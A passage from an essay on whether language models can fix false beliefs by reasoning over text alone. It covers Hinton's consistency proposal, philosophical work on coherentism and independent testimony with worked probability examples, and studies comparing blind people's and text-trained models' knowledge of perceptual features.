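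He used chess to explain the mechanism more fully to Mounk. One network evaluates positions, and another suggests moves. The program then plays out possible continuations of a suggested move. If they keep ending in defeat, training adjusts the second network to suggest that move less often. Slow, explicit reasoning thus trains quick intuition. His example from outside games is a five-year-old who believes that there is a biggest number, then thinks of adding one to it and sees the mistake without any new observation.

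A language model can spend a long time on a question and then train itself to give the result immediately. It can also write many candidate answers and keep the ones in which it finds no mistake, which helps when errors are easier to recognise than to avoid. Both procedures let the model use facts it had read but never combined, though neither adds new facts about the world.

Hinton's proposal for language has no clear equivalent of winning at Go. The rules of Go determine who won, and a simulator can apply them without error. A game played inside a computer is therefore as good a source of evidence about Go as one played on a wooden board, and more computing time yields more evidence. The program can't improve its result just by changing its evaluation of a position. The nearest equivalent to a score in Hinton's proposal is agreement among the model's beliefs, which the model can increase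 by changing a true belief to fit a false one.

A program that has to learn the rules is closer to the position of a language model. DeepMind's later program MuZero plans its moves with a learned model of the game. If such a model had missed Go's ko rule, which stops a player from immediately recapturing a stone in a way that restores the previous position, the program would plan excellent moves for a slightly different game. The mistake would show up in a few games played under the real rules, but not in the plans themselves.

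The model that believes cakes bake at 450°F has the same problem. If it imagined ten thousand cakes and used that belief to decide how each one turned out, none would burn. The error is most likely to surface through a conflict with the model's other beliefs. Its training text probably included the facts that sugar browns well below 450°F and that heat is slow to reach the middle of a thick batter, which together imply a burnt crust around a wet centre. This is the kind of contradiction Hinton has in mind, and the model can find it only because people measured those other things and wrote down the results.

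Hinton partly acknowledged the limit when he told Mounk that the method works very well "in closed worlds" and called mathematics a kind of closed world. He did not discuss how well it would work for history or baking.

In 2023, Patel asked Sutskever whether a model could improve itself without people, as AlphaGo did. Sutskever said "definitely", but that he would not want the teaching to be "100% AI" and preferred that people do 1 per cent of the work. If accuracy is the aim, that 1 per cent would be best used on the uncertain claims on which many other beliefs depend, such as the date of the exhibition.

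By 2025 Sutskever thought that the old form of self-play, in which agents compete against one another, was too narrow and mainly taught skills such as negotiation and strategy. He saw debates between models, and setups that reward one model for finding mistakes in another's work, as its successor. A second model can catch slips in reasoning, but it is less likely to catch an error that both models share. Sutskever himself told Patel that pretrained models are all much alike because they learn from the same data, so the critic will have read the same copies of the plaque as the model it is checking.

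### Three frames of a falling apple

Current models reason imperfectly, so their failures don't show how much a better reasoner could get from the same text. Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a much better one in *That Alien Message*, a story in which the average person has an IQ of 140 by our standards. One day the stars begin to flicker, one each second, each getting brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256. The flickering stops after about six weeks, having delivered 4,194,304 bits.

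People find that neighbouring cells resemble each other when the bits are arranged in a grid, and they spend years looking for a simple process that could have produced it. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and test the students' theories on the other 224. Two explanations remain: the grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or the output of a cellular automaton, a simple program that updates a grid of cells by fixed rules. Ten years later a second grid arrives. It fits small movements of the five-dimensional objects and is unlike anything the leading automaton theories predicted.

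In the story, Yudkowsky argues that people use only a tiny part of the information in what they observe. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but Einstein's would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration".

Yudkowsky accepts that there are limits to what can be inferred. Each extra bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so twenty bits can single out one hypothesis from at most about a million equally likely ones. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. These limits apply equally to documents. A hundred copies of the plaque, for example, carry no more information than one plaque and a list of the copyists.

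The standard for an ideal reasoner in the story is Solomonoff induction, a mathematical procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and favours the shorter ones. It is far too demanding to run. Roughly, after data D, a hypothesis h gets a weight proportional to

2^(−length of h in bits) × P(D | h)

If two hypotheses give the data the same probability, their relative weight depends only on their lengths. One that is ten bits shorter gets 1,024 times the weight, however much of this data the reasoner collects. Favoring the shorter hypothesis is usually sensible, but it can lead to a false belief. For example, "the bridge opened in 1932 and the plaque is correct" is shorter than "the bridge opened in 1931 and the engraver made a mistake". An ideal reasoner will prefer the first, even if it is false, unless some other text fits the second better.

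A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes the same kind of objection to the falling apple in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (titotal, 2023). He or she grants that the first images carry a lot of information, and that two images of a slightly rotated apple might be enough to work out that there are solid objects in three dimensions. But the gains shrink quickly, because once the reasoner knows that the apple speeds up at a constant rate, the twenty-first frame adds little to the first twenty.

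The frames also fit many other theories. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, the apple might respond to some unseen property like electric charge, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an invisible object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. A video of two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against it, since they don't visibly approach each other. The attraction between two small apples half a metre apart is only two or three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. To measure this kind of force in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed purpose-built equipment, including a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out moving air.

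titotal also played a trick on the reader. The pictures of an apple and some grass that illustrate the argument are computer graphics, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A reasoner who inferred either from them would have been wrong about where the pictures came from.

These objections work well against the claim that three frames would make Newton's theory likely, which is how titotal reads the story. They work less well against the claim that an ideal reasoner would have thought of general relativity. Einstein's path to the theory began with the observation that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from steady acceleration, which is very similar to titotal's spaceship example. The story itself distinguishes thinking of a theory from having grounds to believe it. Its cleverest people spent years on one grid without deciding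 between two theories, and new data settled the question within 128 bits.

A language model starts with far more than three frames. Its training text describes Cavendish's experiment and the orbit of Mercury, so people have already isolated many of the variables for it. titotal's argument matters most for claims on which nobody has recorded the decisive observation. If the documents would be word for word the same whether the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932, a reasoner that relies only on them will give the same answer either way, so it must be wrong in at least one case.

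### A bag of map pieces

Even when the decisive observations are in the text, a model has to combine them. Wentworth (2025), in *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, doubts that models do this. He imagines photographing small parts of a world map, putting the photographs in a bag and forgetting the original. On his account, a person would assemble the photographs into one map, but a language model would leave them as separate pieces. It could join three or four to answer a question, but it would never look at the whole and think of continental drift, or notice that some pieces can't fit together.

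Wentworth's evidence comes from watching models write mathematical proofs. They would define a symbol one way and later assume something incompatible about it. He compares this to a crystal that starts growing in two places, where each region is orderly but the two don't line up when they meet. Sutskever's example of the alternating bugs sounds like the same problem. Both men were describing the models of 2025, and Wentworth says his account is what he thinks with his "skeptic hat" on.

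If Wentworth is right, Hinton's procedure will often fail before any revision begins, because the model won't notice the contradiction. In the bridge example, the three beliefs are that the bridge opened in 1932, that it opened with the exhibition, and that the exhibition opened in May 1931. Any two of them are consistent, so a model that compared its beliefs only in pairs would find nothing wrong. A million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs and 170 quadrillion groups of three. No system could check them all, so it needs some sense of which beliefs belong together.

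Several people replied to Wentworth that humans have the same failing. One commenter, Dweomite, had assumed while playing a strategy game that a fixed bonus to food was worth about as much as the same bonus to industry, and that equal percentage bonuses were also worth about the same. Dweomite played for dozens of hours before noticing that these can't both be true at the game's usual levels of food and industry. Others pointed out that professional mathematicians also change the meaning of a symbol mid-proof, and that millions of people had looked at good maps without thinking of continental drift.

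The comparison weakens the claim that models lack something all people have. It doesn't help Hinton much, because no one learns from a contradiction they don't notice. Another commenter helps his case more by suggesting that a model could keep a running list of its definitions and check each new step against it. Careful people do roughly the same, and it doesn't require a new kind of mind.

Wentworth also concedes that larger models seem to assemble larger consistent pieces. He calls this "a pretty decent argument" that they may end up working like human minds, though he finds the improvement painfully slow relative to the increase in size. He suggests that people can notice and repair an inconsistency without growing a brain three times as large, but he isn't confident of that. If the trend continues, the limit he describes is temporary.

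For more than a century, maps showed Sandy Island, which does not exist, in the Coral Sea between Australia and New Caledonia. In 2012, scientists on an Australian research ship noticed that their navigation charts gave a depth of about 1,400 metres at a spot where their other maps showed land. A language model with both sets of maps could have found that conflict, and might have guessed that the depth was more trustworthy because somebody had presumably measured it. The scientists checked by sailing to the spot, and found open water.

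## The view that consistency only strengthens beliefs that already have support

The conflict between the two sets of Coral Sea maps did not by itself show which set was wrong about Sandy Island. A third view of what reasoning over text can achieve starts from this limit. Its defenders accept that agreement among claims can turn weak support into strong support, but deny that it can create support where there was none.

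Philosophers call this position weak foundationalism. It competes with coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified because they fit together. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, a theory is coherentist only if it holds that coherence can create justification from scratch, not just strengthen existing justification. The debate is mostly about witnesses and memories, but its mathematics applies to any reader who has only reports to rely on.

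### What a contradiction leaves open

Suppose that the documents about the invented bridge contain four claims.

- G: the bridge opened in 1930 (guidebook).
- P: the bridge opened in 1932 (plaque).
- M: the bridge and the exhibition opened on the same day (memoir).
- X: the exhibition opened in May 1931 (catalogues).

These can't all be true. A maximal consistent subset is a selection that contains no contradiction but would contain one if any other claim from the list joined it. Here there are five:

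{M, X}, {G, M}, {G, X}, {P, M}, {P, X}

Each set keeps two claims and drops two, so a rule of keeping as many claims as possible doesn't determine which to accept. The sets also differ on what happened, since {M, X} implies that the bridge opened in May 1931 and {P, M} implies that the exhibition was in 1932.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed in 1973 to list such subsets and accept the most plausible one. If the catalogues are the most plausible source, {G, M} and {P, M} are ruled out. The other three subsets still give three different years for the bridge, and choosing among them requires comparing the memoir, the guidebook and the plaque, using information about them that logic does not supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that plausibility in Rescher's sense has no obvious relation to coherence as mutual support.

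Paul Thagard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, chooses which claims to accept by how they explain one another. In his model, a claim has a positive link to whatever explains it, and a reader satisfies that link by accepting both or rejecting both. Rival explanations have a negative link, which a reader satisfies by accepting one and rejecting the other. The best division into accepted and rejected claims is the one that satisfies the most links.

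Sandy Island is a small test case. The two observations are that someone measured deep water at the spot and that old maps show land. "There is an island" explains only the maps. "There is open water, and mapmakers copied an old mistake" explains both observations. There are three positive links and one negative link, and a reader may not accept both explanations. Accepting open water and both observations satisfies three links. Accepting the island and the maps while rejecting open water and the measurement also satisfies three, because rejecting both a claim and its explanation satisfies the link between them. A reader could therefore keep believing in the island by denying that anyone had measured the depth.

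Thagard's principle of data priority guards against this by giving descriptions of observations some acceptability of their own. If each accepted observation gets one extra point, open water wins by 5 to 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore classes his theory as a form of weak foundationalism. A model that only reads could apply the same principle, but it would first have to tell which sentences report observations and which repeat an older map.

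### Unreliable witnesses who agree

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis defined a set of reported facts as coherent if each is more probable given that the rest are true. "John was at the scene of the robbery", "John owns the type of gun the robber used" and "John deposited a large sum the next day" form a coherent set.

In 1946 Lewis described several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report would do little to make the story credible, but agreement could make it highly probable, because a mistaken witness could have told so many other false stories. Elgin (2005), in *Non-Foundationalist Epistemology*, gives the example of a Latin book stolen from a school locker. Of the three witnesses, Anne was probably thinking about a proof, Ben often forgets his glasses and Chauncy is a habitual liar. They aren't on speaking terms, yet all three report a thief with spiked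 green hair. Three such witnesses would be unlikely to give the same false description.

Lewis held that each report must have some credibility of its own before agreement can add to it. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that in Lewis's own example "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". BonJour thought that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only available explanation. If he was right, a model could start with documents it had no reason to trust, look for agreement among them and end up with well-supported beliefs.

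### Why worthless reports stay worthless

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that BonJour's claim fails under a natural reading of its terms, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true. The proof needs two assumptions, with all probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

Conditional independence means that, once it is settled whether A is true, one report makes no difference to the probability of the other:

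P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A) = P(E₂ | ¬A)

The reports have no individual credibility if each alone leaves the probability of A where it was:

P(A | E₁) = P(A | E₂) = P(A)

Bayes's theorem, written in odds, then gives

P(A | E₁, E₂) ÷ P(¬A | E₁, E₂) = [P(A) ÷ P(¬A)] × [P(E₁ | A) ÷ P(E₁ | ¬A)] × [P(E₂ | A) ÷ P(E₂ | ¬A)]

Each report contributes one factor, which is the probability of the report if A is true divided by its probability if A is false. Conditional independence allows these factors to be multiplied. A report that does not change the probability of A on its own has a factor of exactly 1, so even a thousand such reports together leave the odds of A unchanged.

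Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, gives a case where this view is obviously right. Tim and Tam each flip a fair coin and report that an event happened if their own coin lands heads. Both coins land heads, so both report the event, but their agreement is no reason to believe it happened.

Lewis's witnesses are different, although the difference can be very small. Suppose a question has 100 equally likely answers. Each witness knows the answer with probability 0.1 and otherwise picks one at random. A witness then gives the true answer with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and any particular false answer with probability 0.009. Each report multiplies the odds of the answer given by 0.109 ÷ 0.009, or about 12. The probability of that answer rises from 0.01 to about 0.11 after one report, 0.60 after two that agree and 0.95 after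 three.

One report from such a witness makes the answer eleven times as probable as it was, and later reports build on that increase. After the first report the answer is still wrong about nine times in ten, so it is understandable that BonJour thought these witnesses needed no credibility. If the witnesses never know the answer, however, each report multiplies the probability by 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1, and it stays at 0.01 however many of them agree.

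The example also supports part of BonJour's idea, that agreement can reveal who is reliable. Before anyone speaks, the chance that the first witness knows the answer is 0.10. One report doesn't change this, because there is nothing to compare it with. Once a second witness agrees, the chance rises to about 0.55. If it had started at zero, agreement could not have raised it. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, works through Olsson's version, in which witnesses are either perfectly reliable or completely random. In that version, someone whose opinion doesn't change at all after one report must already be certain that the witnesses are random, and so would see any amount of agreement as a coincidence.

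In a second example, a reader is wrong about the independence or reliability of ten documents that assert a claim with a prior probability of 0.1.

| The ten reports | Combined factor | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each 1.5 times likelier if the claim is true | 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 57.7 | 0.87 |
| Ten copies of one such report | 1.5 | 0.14 |
| Independent and worthless | 1 | 0.10 |
| Independent, each 1.5 times likelier if the claim is false | 1 ÷ 57.7 | 0.002 |

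The ten documents could be word for word the same in all four cases. A reader who assumes the first case when the fourth is correct will be fairly confident of something that is almost certainly false. To do better, the reader needs to know something about where the documents came from, or to estimate the reliability of many sources at once from how they agree and disagree elsewhere.

### Attempts to start from nothing

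Coherentists have answered that the proof misstates their position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, William Roche reads BonJour as saying only that a single report leaves its claim as likely to be false as true, so that P(A | E₁) = 0.5. A report can meet this condition and still greatly raise the claim's probability. If a claim starts at 0.01 and one report brings it to 0.5, that report has multiplied the odds by 99, and a second independent, equally informative report brings the claim to 0.99. Agreement has such a large effect here because each report is already very informative on its own.

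Huemer later rejected his own 1997 refutation. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (Huemer, 2011), he argues that conditional independence is a stronger condition than coherentists need. The condition is meant to exclude a witness who simply repeats what another has said. But coherence can count as long as, after one witness asserts A, the other is more likely to agree if A is true than if A is false. As an example with invented figures, suppose that A has a 50% chance of being true and that two witnesses behave as follows.

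| | Both assert A | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases where A is true | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 100 cases where A is false | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |

Each witness asserts A in 50 cases out of 100 whether or not A is true, so one report alone gives no support for A. Two reports together raise the probability of A to 0.8, so in this case agreement creates support that neither report provides alone.

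The probability is also 0.8 if neither witness asserts A. Huemer shows that something like this always follows from the weaker assumptions, and he calls it an undesired conclusion. Such witnesses are also hard to imagine, since neither responds to whether A is true, yet they agree with each other more often when it is. In his earlier review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence* (Huemer, 2006), Huemer said that a coherentist would find this assumption no easier to justify than the usual pair.

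Huemer's solution is to redefine a worthless report. A report now lacks credibility if the probability of A stays at its starting value when the other witness fails to back the report up, so that P(A | E₁, ¬E₂) = P(A). This removes the odd result about silence, but the first witness still has some credibility by the ordinary test. After the first report, the second witness will either agree, which raises the probability of A, or not agree, which leaves it at its starting value. The average of these two outcomes is above the starting value, so the first report has already raised the probability of A. Huemer concludes that probability theory alone doesn't refute coherentism, though he still doesn't find coherentism plausible.

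Agreement on details may be a more promising case. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the results about independent testimonies don't apply when the testimonies agree on incidental details. For example, two people might name the same thief and both mention a broken umbrella. We can know who the thief was without knowing whether there was an umbrella, so the reports can still be connected through the scene both people saw. Copying would also produce matching details, so they are useful only when copying is unlikely.

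Poston replies in *Coherence & Confirmation* that noticing that reports cohere can change how much each is worth as evidence. One night he saw a curious shadow in his two-year-old son's bedroom and dismissed it. A day later the boy said something like "snake", and a few days after that the boy's six-year-old sister, while playing with him, said "Oh, it's a snake". Both children often pretended to see animals, but after the third event Poston began to take the idea seriously, searched the room and found a snake. In his view, the reports were worthless to him until he noticed that they cohered.

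Poston compares this to assuming that a coin is fair and then seeing 723 heads in 1,000 flips. Under the standard rule for updating probabilities, someone certain that the coin is fair can never learn otherwise. He suggests that such a person should go back to more basic standards of evidence and assign some probability to the coin being biased.

This describes well how people revise what they had taken for granted, but it doesn't show that agreement is evidence on its own. Someone who saw even a one-in-a-million chance that the coin favoured heads by about that much would have been nearly certain of it after those 1,000 flips, so the standard rule fails only for someone who had no doubt at all. The children's remarks were informative because there was a snake in the room. They would have fitted together just as well if both children had been acting out a picture book.

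Poston considers the objection that the toddler's remark would have slightly moved an ideal reasoner. He answers that it might have, but wouldn't have to. That may be enough to defend the father's rationality, but accuracy depends on whether the snake had anything to do with the remarks. Poston himself has accepted a version of the requirement. Syndicate's *Reason and Explanation* quotes him as writing that without some initial probability in the data, "mere coherence cannot raise the probability of the belief".

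Poston's paper on explanatory coherence uses Thagard's links instead of probability. With one witness of unknown reliability, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" tie at two points each. With two such witnesses who agree, the division in which both are truthful and independent scores 12, and no other division scores higher. Poston concludes that agreement has the effect BonJour claimed.

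The rival explanation, that both witnesses are misleading and colluding, scores 11. The one-point difference arises because the model also includes the observation that nobody has seen the witnesses in contact, which independence explains and collusion doesn't. Without that observation, the two explanations tie. The model also leaves out the possibility that the witnesses independently made the same mistake, as many doctors might have done in blaming bad air for disease. So in this example too, preferring the explanation that the witnesses are truthful depends on knowing more about them than that they agree.

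### Whether more coherent means more likely

Lewis required that the sources be independent and that each have some credibility. Two theorems show that even under these conditions, no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is the more probable one, other things being equal.

There are many such measures. One divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by the product of the claims' separate probabilities. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both say "Steve did it", their claims score 1 on the first measure and 10 on Shogenji's. If both say "Steve, Martin or David did it", their claims still score 1 on the first but only about 3.3 on Shogenji's, because their agreement is less striking.

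An early argument by Peter Klein and Ted Warfield against a link between coherence and truth leaves out the evidence for the claims. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together badly, and adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes the set more coherent. Since three claims can't be more probable than two of them, Klein and Warfield concluded that greater coherence need not bring greater probability. But a report that Tweety is a penguin also bears on the other two claims. Luc Bovens and Olsson found cases in which the larger set, given all the reports, is more probable than the smaller set was without the added report.

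Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first impossibility theorem, which takes the reports into account, in 2003. A later version, *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2006), lists four assumptions that cannot all hold: coherence is a property of whole sets of claims, any two sets can be ranked by coherence, the ranking depends only on how probable the claims and their combinations are, and a more coherent set is more credible, other things being equal.

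Their proof compares two sets of three claims. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the claims are false, and let every source have the same reliability r. Here r is 1 minus the ratio of the chance of a report if its claim is false to the chance if it is true, so at r = 0.9 a report is ten times likelier if true, and at r = 0.5 only twice as likely. After three reports, the probability that all three claims are true is

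a₀ ÷ [a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)² + a₃(1 − r)³]

| | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, given reports at r = 0.9 | All true, given reports at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set S | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Set T | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

When the sources are good, two false reports at once are rare, and the main risk is that exactly one claim is false. That is more likely in S, so T is more credible at r = 0.9. When the sources are poor, the large chance of two false claims counts against T, and S is more credible at r = 0.5. Under any definition of coherence, then, neither set can be ranked as more coherent without being less credible at one of these values. Ranking them as equally coherent fails too, because they should then be equally credible.

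Olsson's theorem uses an even simpler case, two witnesses who make the same claim. In *The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005), each is fully reliable with probability r, and otherwise asserts the claim at random with a probability equal to its prior, h. After both have asserted it, the claim's probability is

[h + r(1 − h)]² ÷ [h + r²(1 − h)]

With h = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the probability is 0.60, as in the earlier example with 100 possible answers. With only ten possible answers, so that h = 0.1, it is 0.33. Having more possible answers makes accidental agreement less likely, but it also lowers the claim's initial probability. The second effect matters more if r falls to 0.01, when the probability is 0.04 with 100 answers and 0.12 with ten. So if a measure rates agreement in one of these situations as more coherent than in the other, Olsson can pick a value of r at which the agreement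 rated more coherent is less likely to be true. A measure avoids this problem only if it gives every case of full agreement the same score, and then it can't distinguish between these cases.

Neither theorem affects the calculations about Lewis's witnesses, in which agreement raises the probability of a claim from 0.01 to 0.60. But the general rule that a higher coherence score means a higher probability of truth fails, because the reliability of the sources can change which of two sets of claims is more probable. Bovens and Hartmann also prove that the rule can hold for pairs of claims if both the sources' reliability and the prior probability of the whole pair are held fixed. For larger sets, they would give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked by coherence. In *Why There Cannot Be a Single Probabilistic Measure of Coherence* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2005), they replace the single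 score with several components.

Others object to the choice of which factors the proofs hold equal. Huemer would also fix the prior probability of each separate claim, which rules out comparing S with T because those priors add up to 0.85 in S and 1.25 in T. Schupbach (2007), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, also finds plausible conditions that avoid the theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that adding conditions could eventually make coherence a sign of truth by definition.

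Huemer has a better objection to the idea that coherence depends only on what the reports assert. One witness who repeats a claim asserts the same thing as two who make it independently, but only the two provide the kind of agreement Lewis had in mind. A measure based only on the sentences in a collection of documents would treat ten copies of the plaque like ten separate records. Taking the sources into account corrects this, but it requires knowing who copied whom.

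Some philosophers accept the theorems but value coherence for other reasons. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, higher coherence usually went with higher probability on almost all the established measures. That would make coherence a useful rule of thumb, at least for documents that resemble the simulated cases. Olsson and Stefan Schubert found that in a standard witness case, greater coherence on some measures makes the sources more likely to be reliable, though Schubert later proved that no measure guarantees this in general. None of these results undermine the use of incoherence as a sign that some belief needs another look. Hinton's model uses it this way when it detects that its conclusion conflicts with its beliefs.

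### A coherent system cut off from the world

The oldest objection to coherentism, called the isolation objection, is that a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no connection with anything outside it, because coherence is a relation among beliefs. A related objection is that every coherent system has equally coherent alternatives that contradict it. For example, someone could take a history of the bridge and its town and move every event one year later, adjusting the weekdays and people's ages to match. The new history would be as coherent as the old one, and at most one of them could be true.

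Elgin's example is George Eliot's novel *Middlemarch*, which is far more coherent than the scraps of evidence about the stolen Latin book. Nobody takes this coherence as a reason to believe the novel, because Eliot's skill explains it. Elgin concludes that coherence supports a set of claims only when the best explanation for it is that the claims are at least roughly true. The documents giving the false baking temperature fail this test, because they agreed on 450°F only by Slocum and colleagues' design.

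Most coherentists avoid the isolation objection by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. BonJour, for instance, relied on beliefs that arise spontaneously instead of by inference, though he later moved gradually away from coherentism. The objection therefore applies most to a model that writes its own documents and checks them only against one another, and less to one that reads eyewitness accounts.

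Elgin argues that observations are at first just more candidates for belief. Over time, people find that accounts built on some kinds of observation hold up in later experience, and they learn to give those kinds more weight. This is why, in her view, a glance up from *Middlemarch* is enough to convince a reader that he or she is not in a nineteenth-century drawing room. A model could learn something similar by reading, if it compared old predictions of eclipses with later reports of what people saw in the sky. The reports would have to come from people who had watched the sky, because reports copied from an almanac would agree with it even when it was wrong.

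## How much of the perceivable world can be learned from text

People who watch an eclipse usually write down when it happened, and less often what the light looked like. A reader can learn only what their accounts state or imply. How much a text-only model loses by having no senses therefore depends on how much of what people perceive is stated or implied in text. If very little is, the model lacks most of the evidence it would need to correct mistakes about the physical world.

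### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose yellow was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested ideas like this in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*. They asked 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults to sort cards naming 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by colour.

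| Sorted by | Agreement between the blind and sighted groups (correlation) | How easily sighted people put it into words (index from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour, even though sighted people found colour the easiest to describe and mostly used the same few words for it. If blind people learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have agreed with sighted people most about colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has feathers. This doesn't work for colour, because polar bears, swans and sheep are all white and have little else in common.

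The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, which would be a good guess for most land mammals. But 55 per cent of them correctly said that sharks have scales, compared with 20 per cent of the sighted group, most of whom chose skin, probably because the scales are too fine to see easily. Most studies of this kind score people or models by their agreement with sighted people, so a low score doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

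Blind people may also know an object's colour without making much use of it. Kim and colleagues describe an earlier study in which blind people, even those who correctly said that bananas are yellow, gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging which objects were similar. Language can pass on associations that aren't facts. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

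Blind people seem to learn how colour works more reliably than they learn which colour goes with which animal. According to the National Eye Institute (2021), a later experiment by Bedny's group found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various manufactured objects would have. Both groups expected more colours in a fairy-tale book than in an instruction manual, and more in fruit sweets than in painkillers. One blind participant explained that colours grab a child's attention. The average correlation with a separate sighted group's estimates was 0.59 for individual blind participants and 0.72 for individual sighted participants.

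Animals may be an unusually hard case. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that blind and sighted people differed most on animals, but gestured about equally often for objects that people handle. Blind people can still touch a book and hear a dog, so these studies only test the absence of sight. A text-only model has no senses, though it was trained on far more text than any person has read.

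### Comparing human and model ratings

Hauptman and colleagues also gave their task to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. Its estimates correlated at 0.5 on average with those of both blind and sighted participants. Like the participants, it gave more colours to objects whose colour matters to their purpose, but some of its guesses were odd. For example, it gave scrapbooking tape far more colours than the other objects, while blind participants put the tape only a little above average and sighted participants put it below average. It did better on arbitrary colour facts and correctly called axolotls pink, whereas in one earlier study only half of the blind participants labelled bananas yellow.

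Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with existing human ratings from two large surveys. Seven of the 18 scales measured properties such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience what the word refers to through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through movements of a particular body part. The researchers gave each model nearly the same instructions as the human raters and ran it four times. They tested whether a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no credible evidence that the model agreed less well.

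| Model | Training data, according to Xu and colleagues | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Neither text-only model reached the human level on any sensory or movement scale. Xu and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 to images, because the model improved most on the scales most closely related to vision. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that the correlation with human ratings on the vision scale rose from 0.27 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-4. Across all 18 scales, how closely a scale relates to vision explained 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement, but only 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement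 over PaLM.

The evidence that training on images helps is weaker than these percentages suggest. GPT-4 also reached the human level on taste and on sensations from inside the body, which photographs don't record. Gemini was also trained on images, yet it was further from the human level on the vision scale than GPT-3.5, which was not. The companies disclosed too little to separate the effect of images from that of a larger or better-trained model. Xu and colleagues count GPT-4 as trained on images, while Hauptman and colleagues treat it as text-only.

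Ratings are also an indirect measure of knowledge. A model that gives "flower" a 3 for smell where most people give it a 4 hasn't made a false statement about flowers. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which models gave much more human-like ratings after further training on a sample of human ratings. The models may already have had some of the information and had to learn how people use the scale, or the sample may have taught them something new, though still through numbers that people wrote down. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, text-only models are a poor stand-in for minds without sensory information.

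Models differ from people even on abstract concepts when a different kind of test is used. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list the properties of such concepts, and their lists consistently differed a good deal from people's. But the study also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside two of Google's Gemma 3 models, so a model can represent such properties without mentioning them when people would.

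### Models that have seen pictures

A better way to isolate the effect of images is to compare a text-only model with a version of it trained further on images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge in Large Language Models?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes several such pairs among the 30 models it tests. Of the more than 1,700 items in its benchmark, 349 test whether a model represents a sensory word as closer to its synonym than to its antonym. The other 1,400 are multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin, or whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back.

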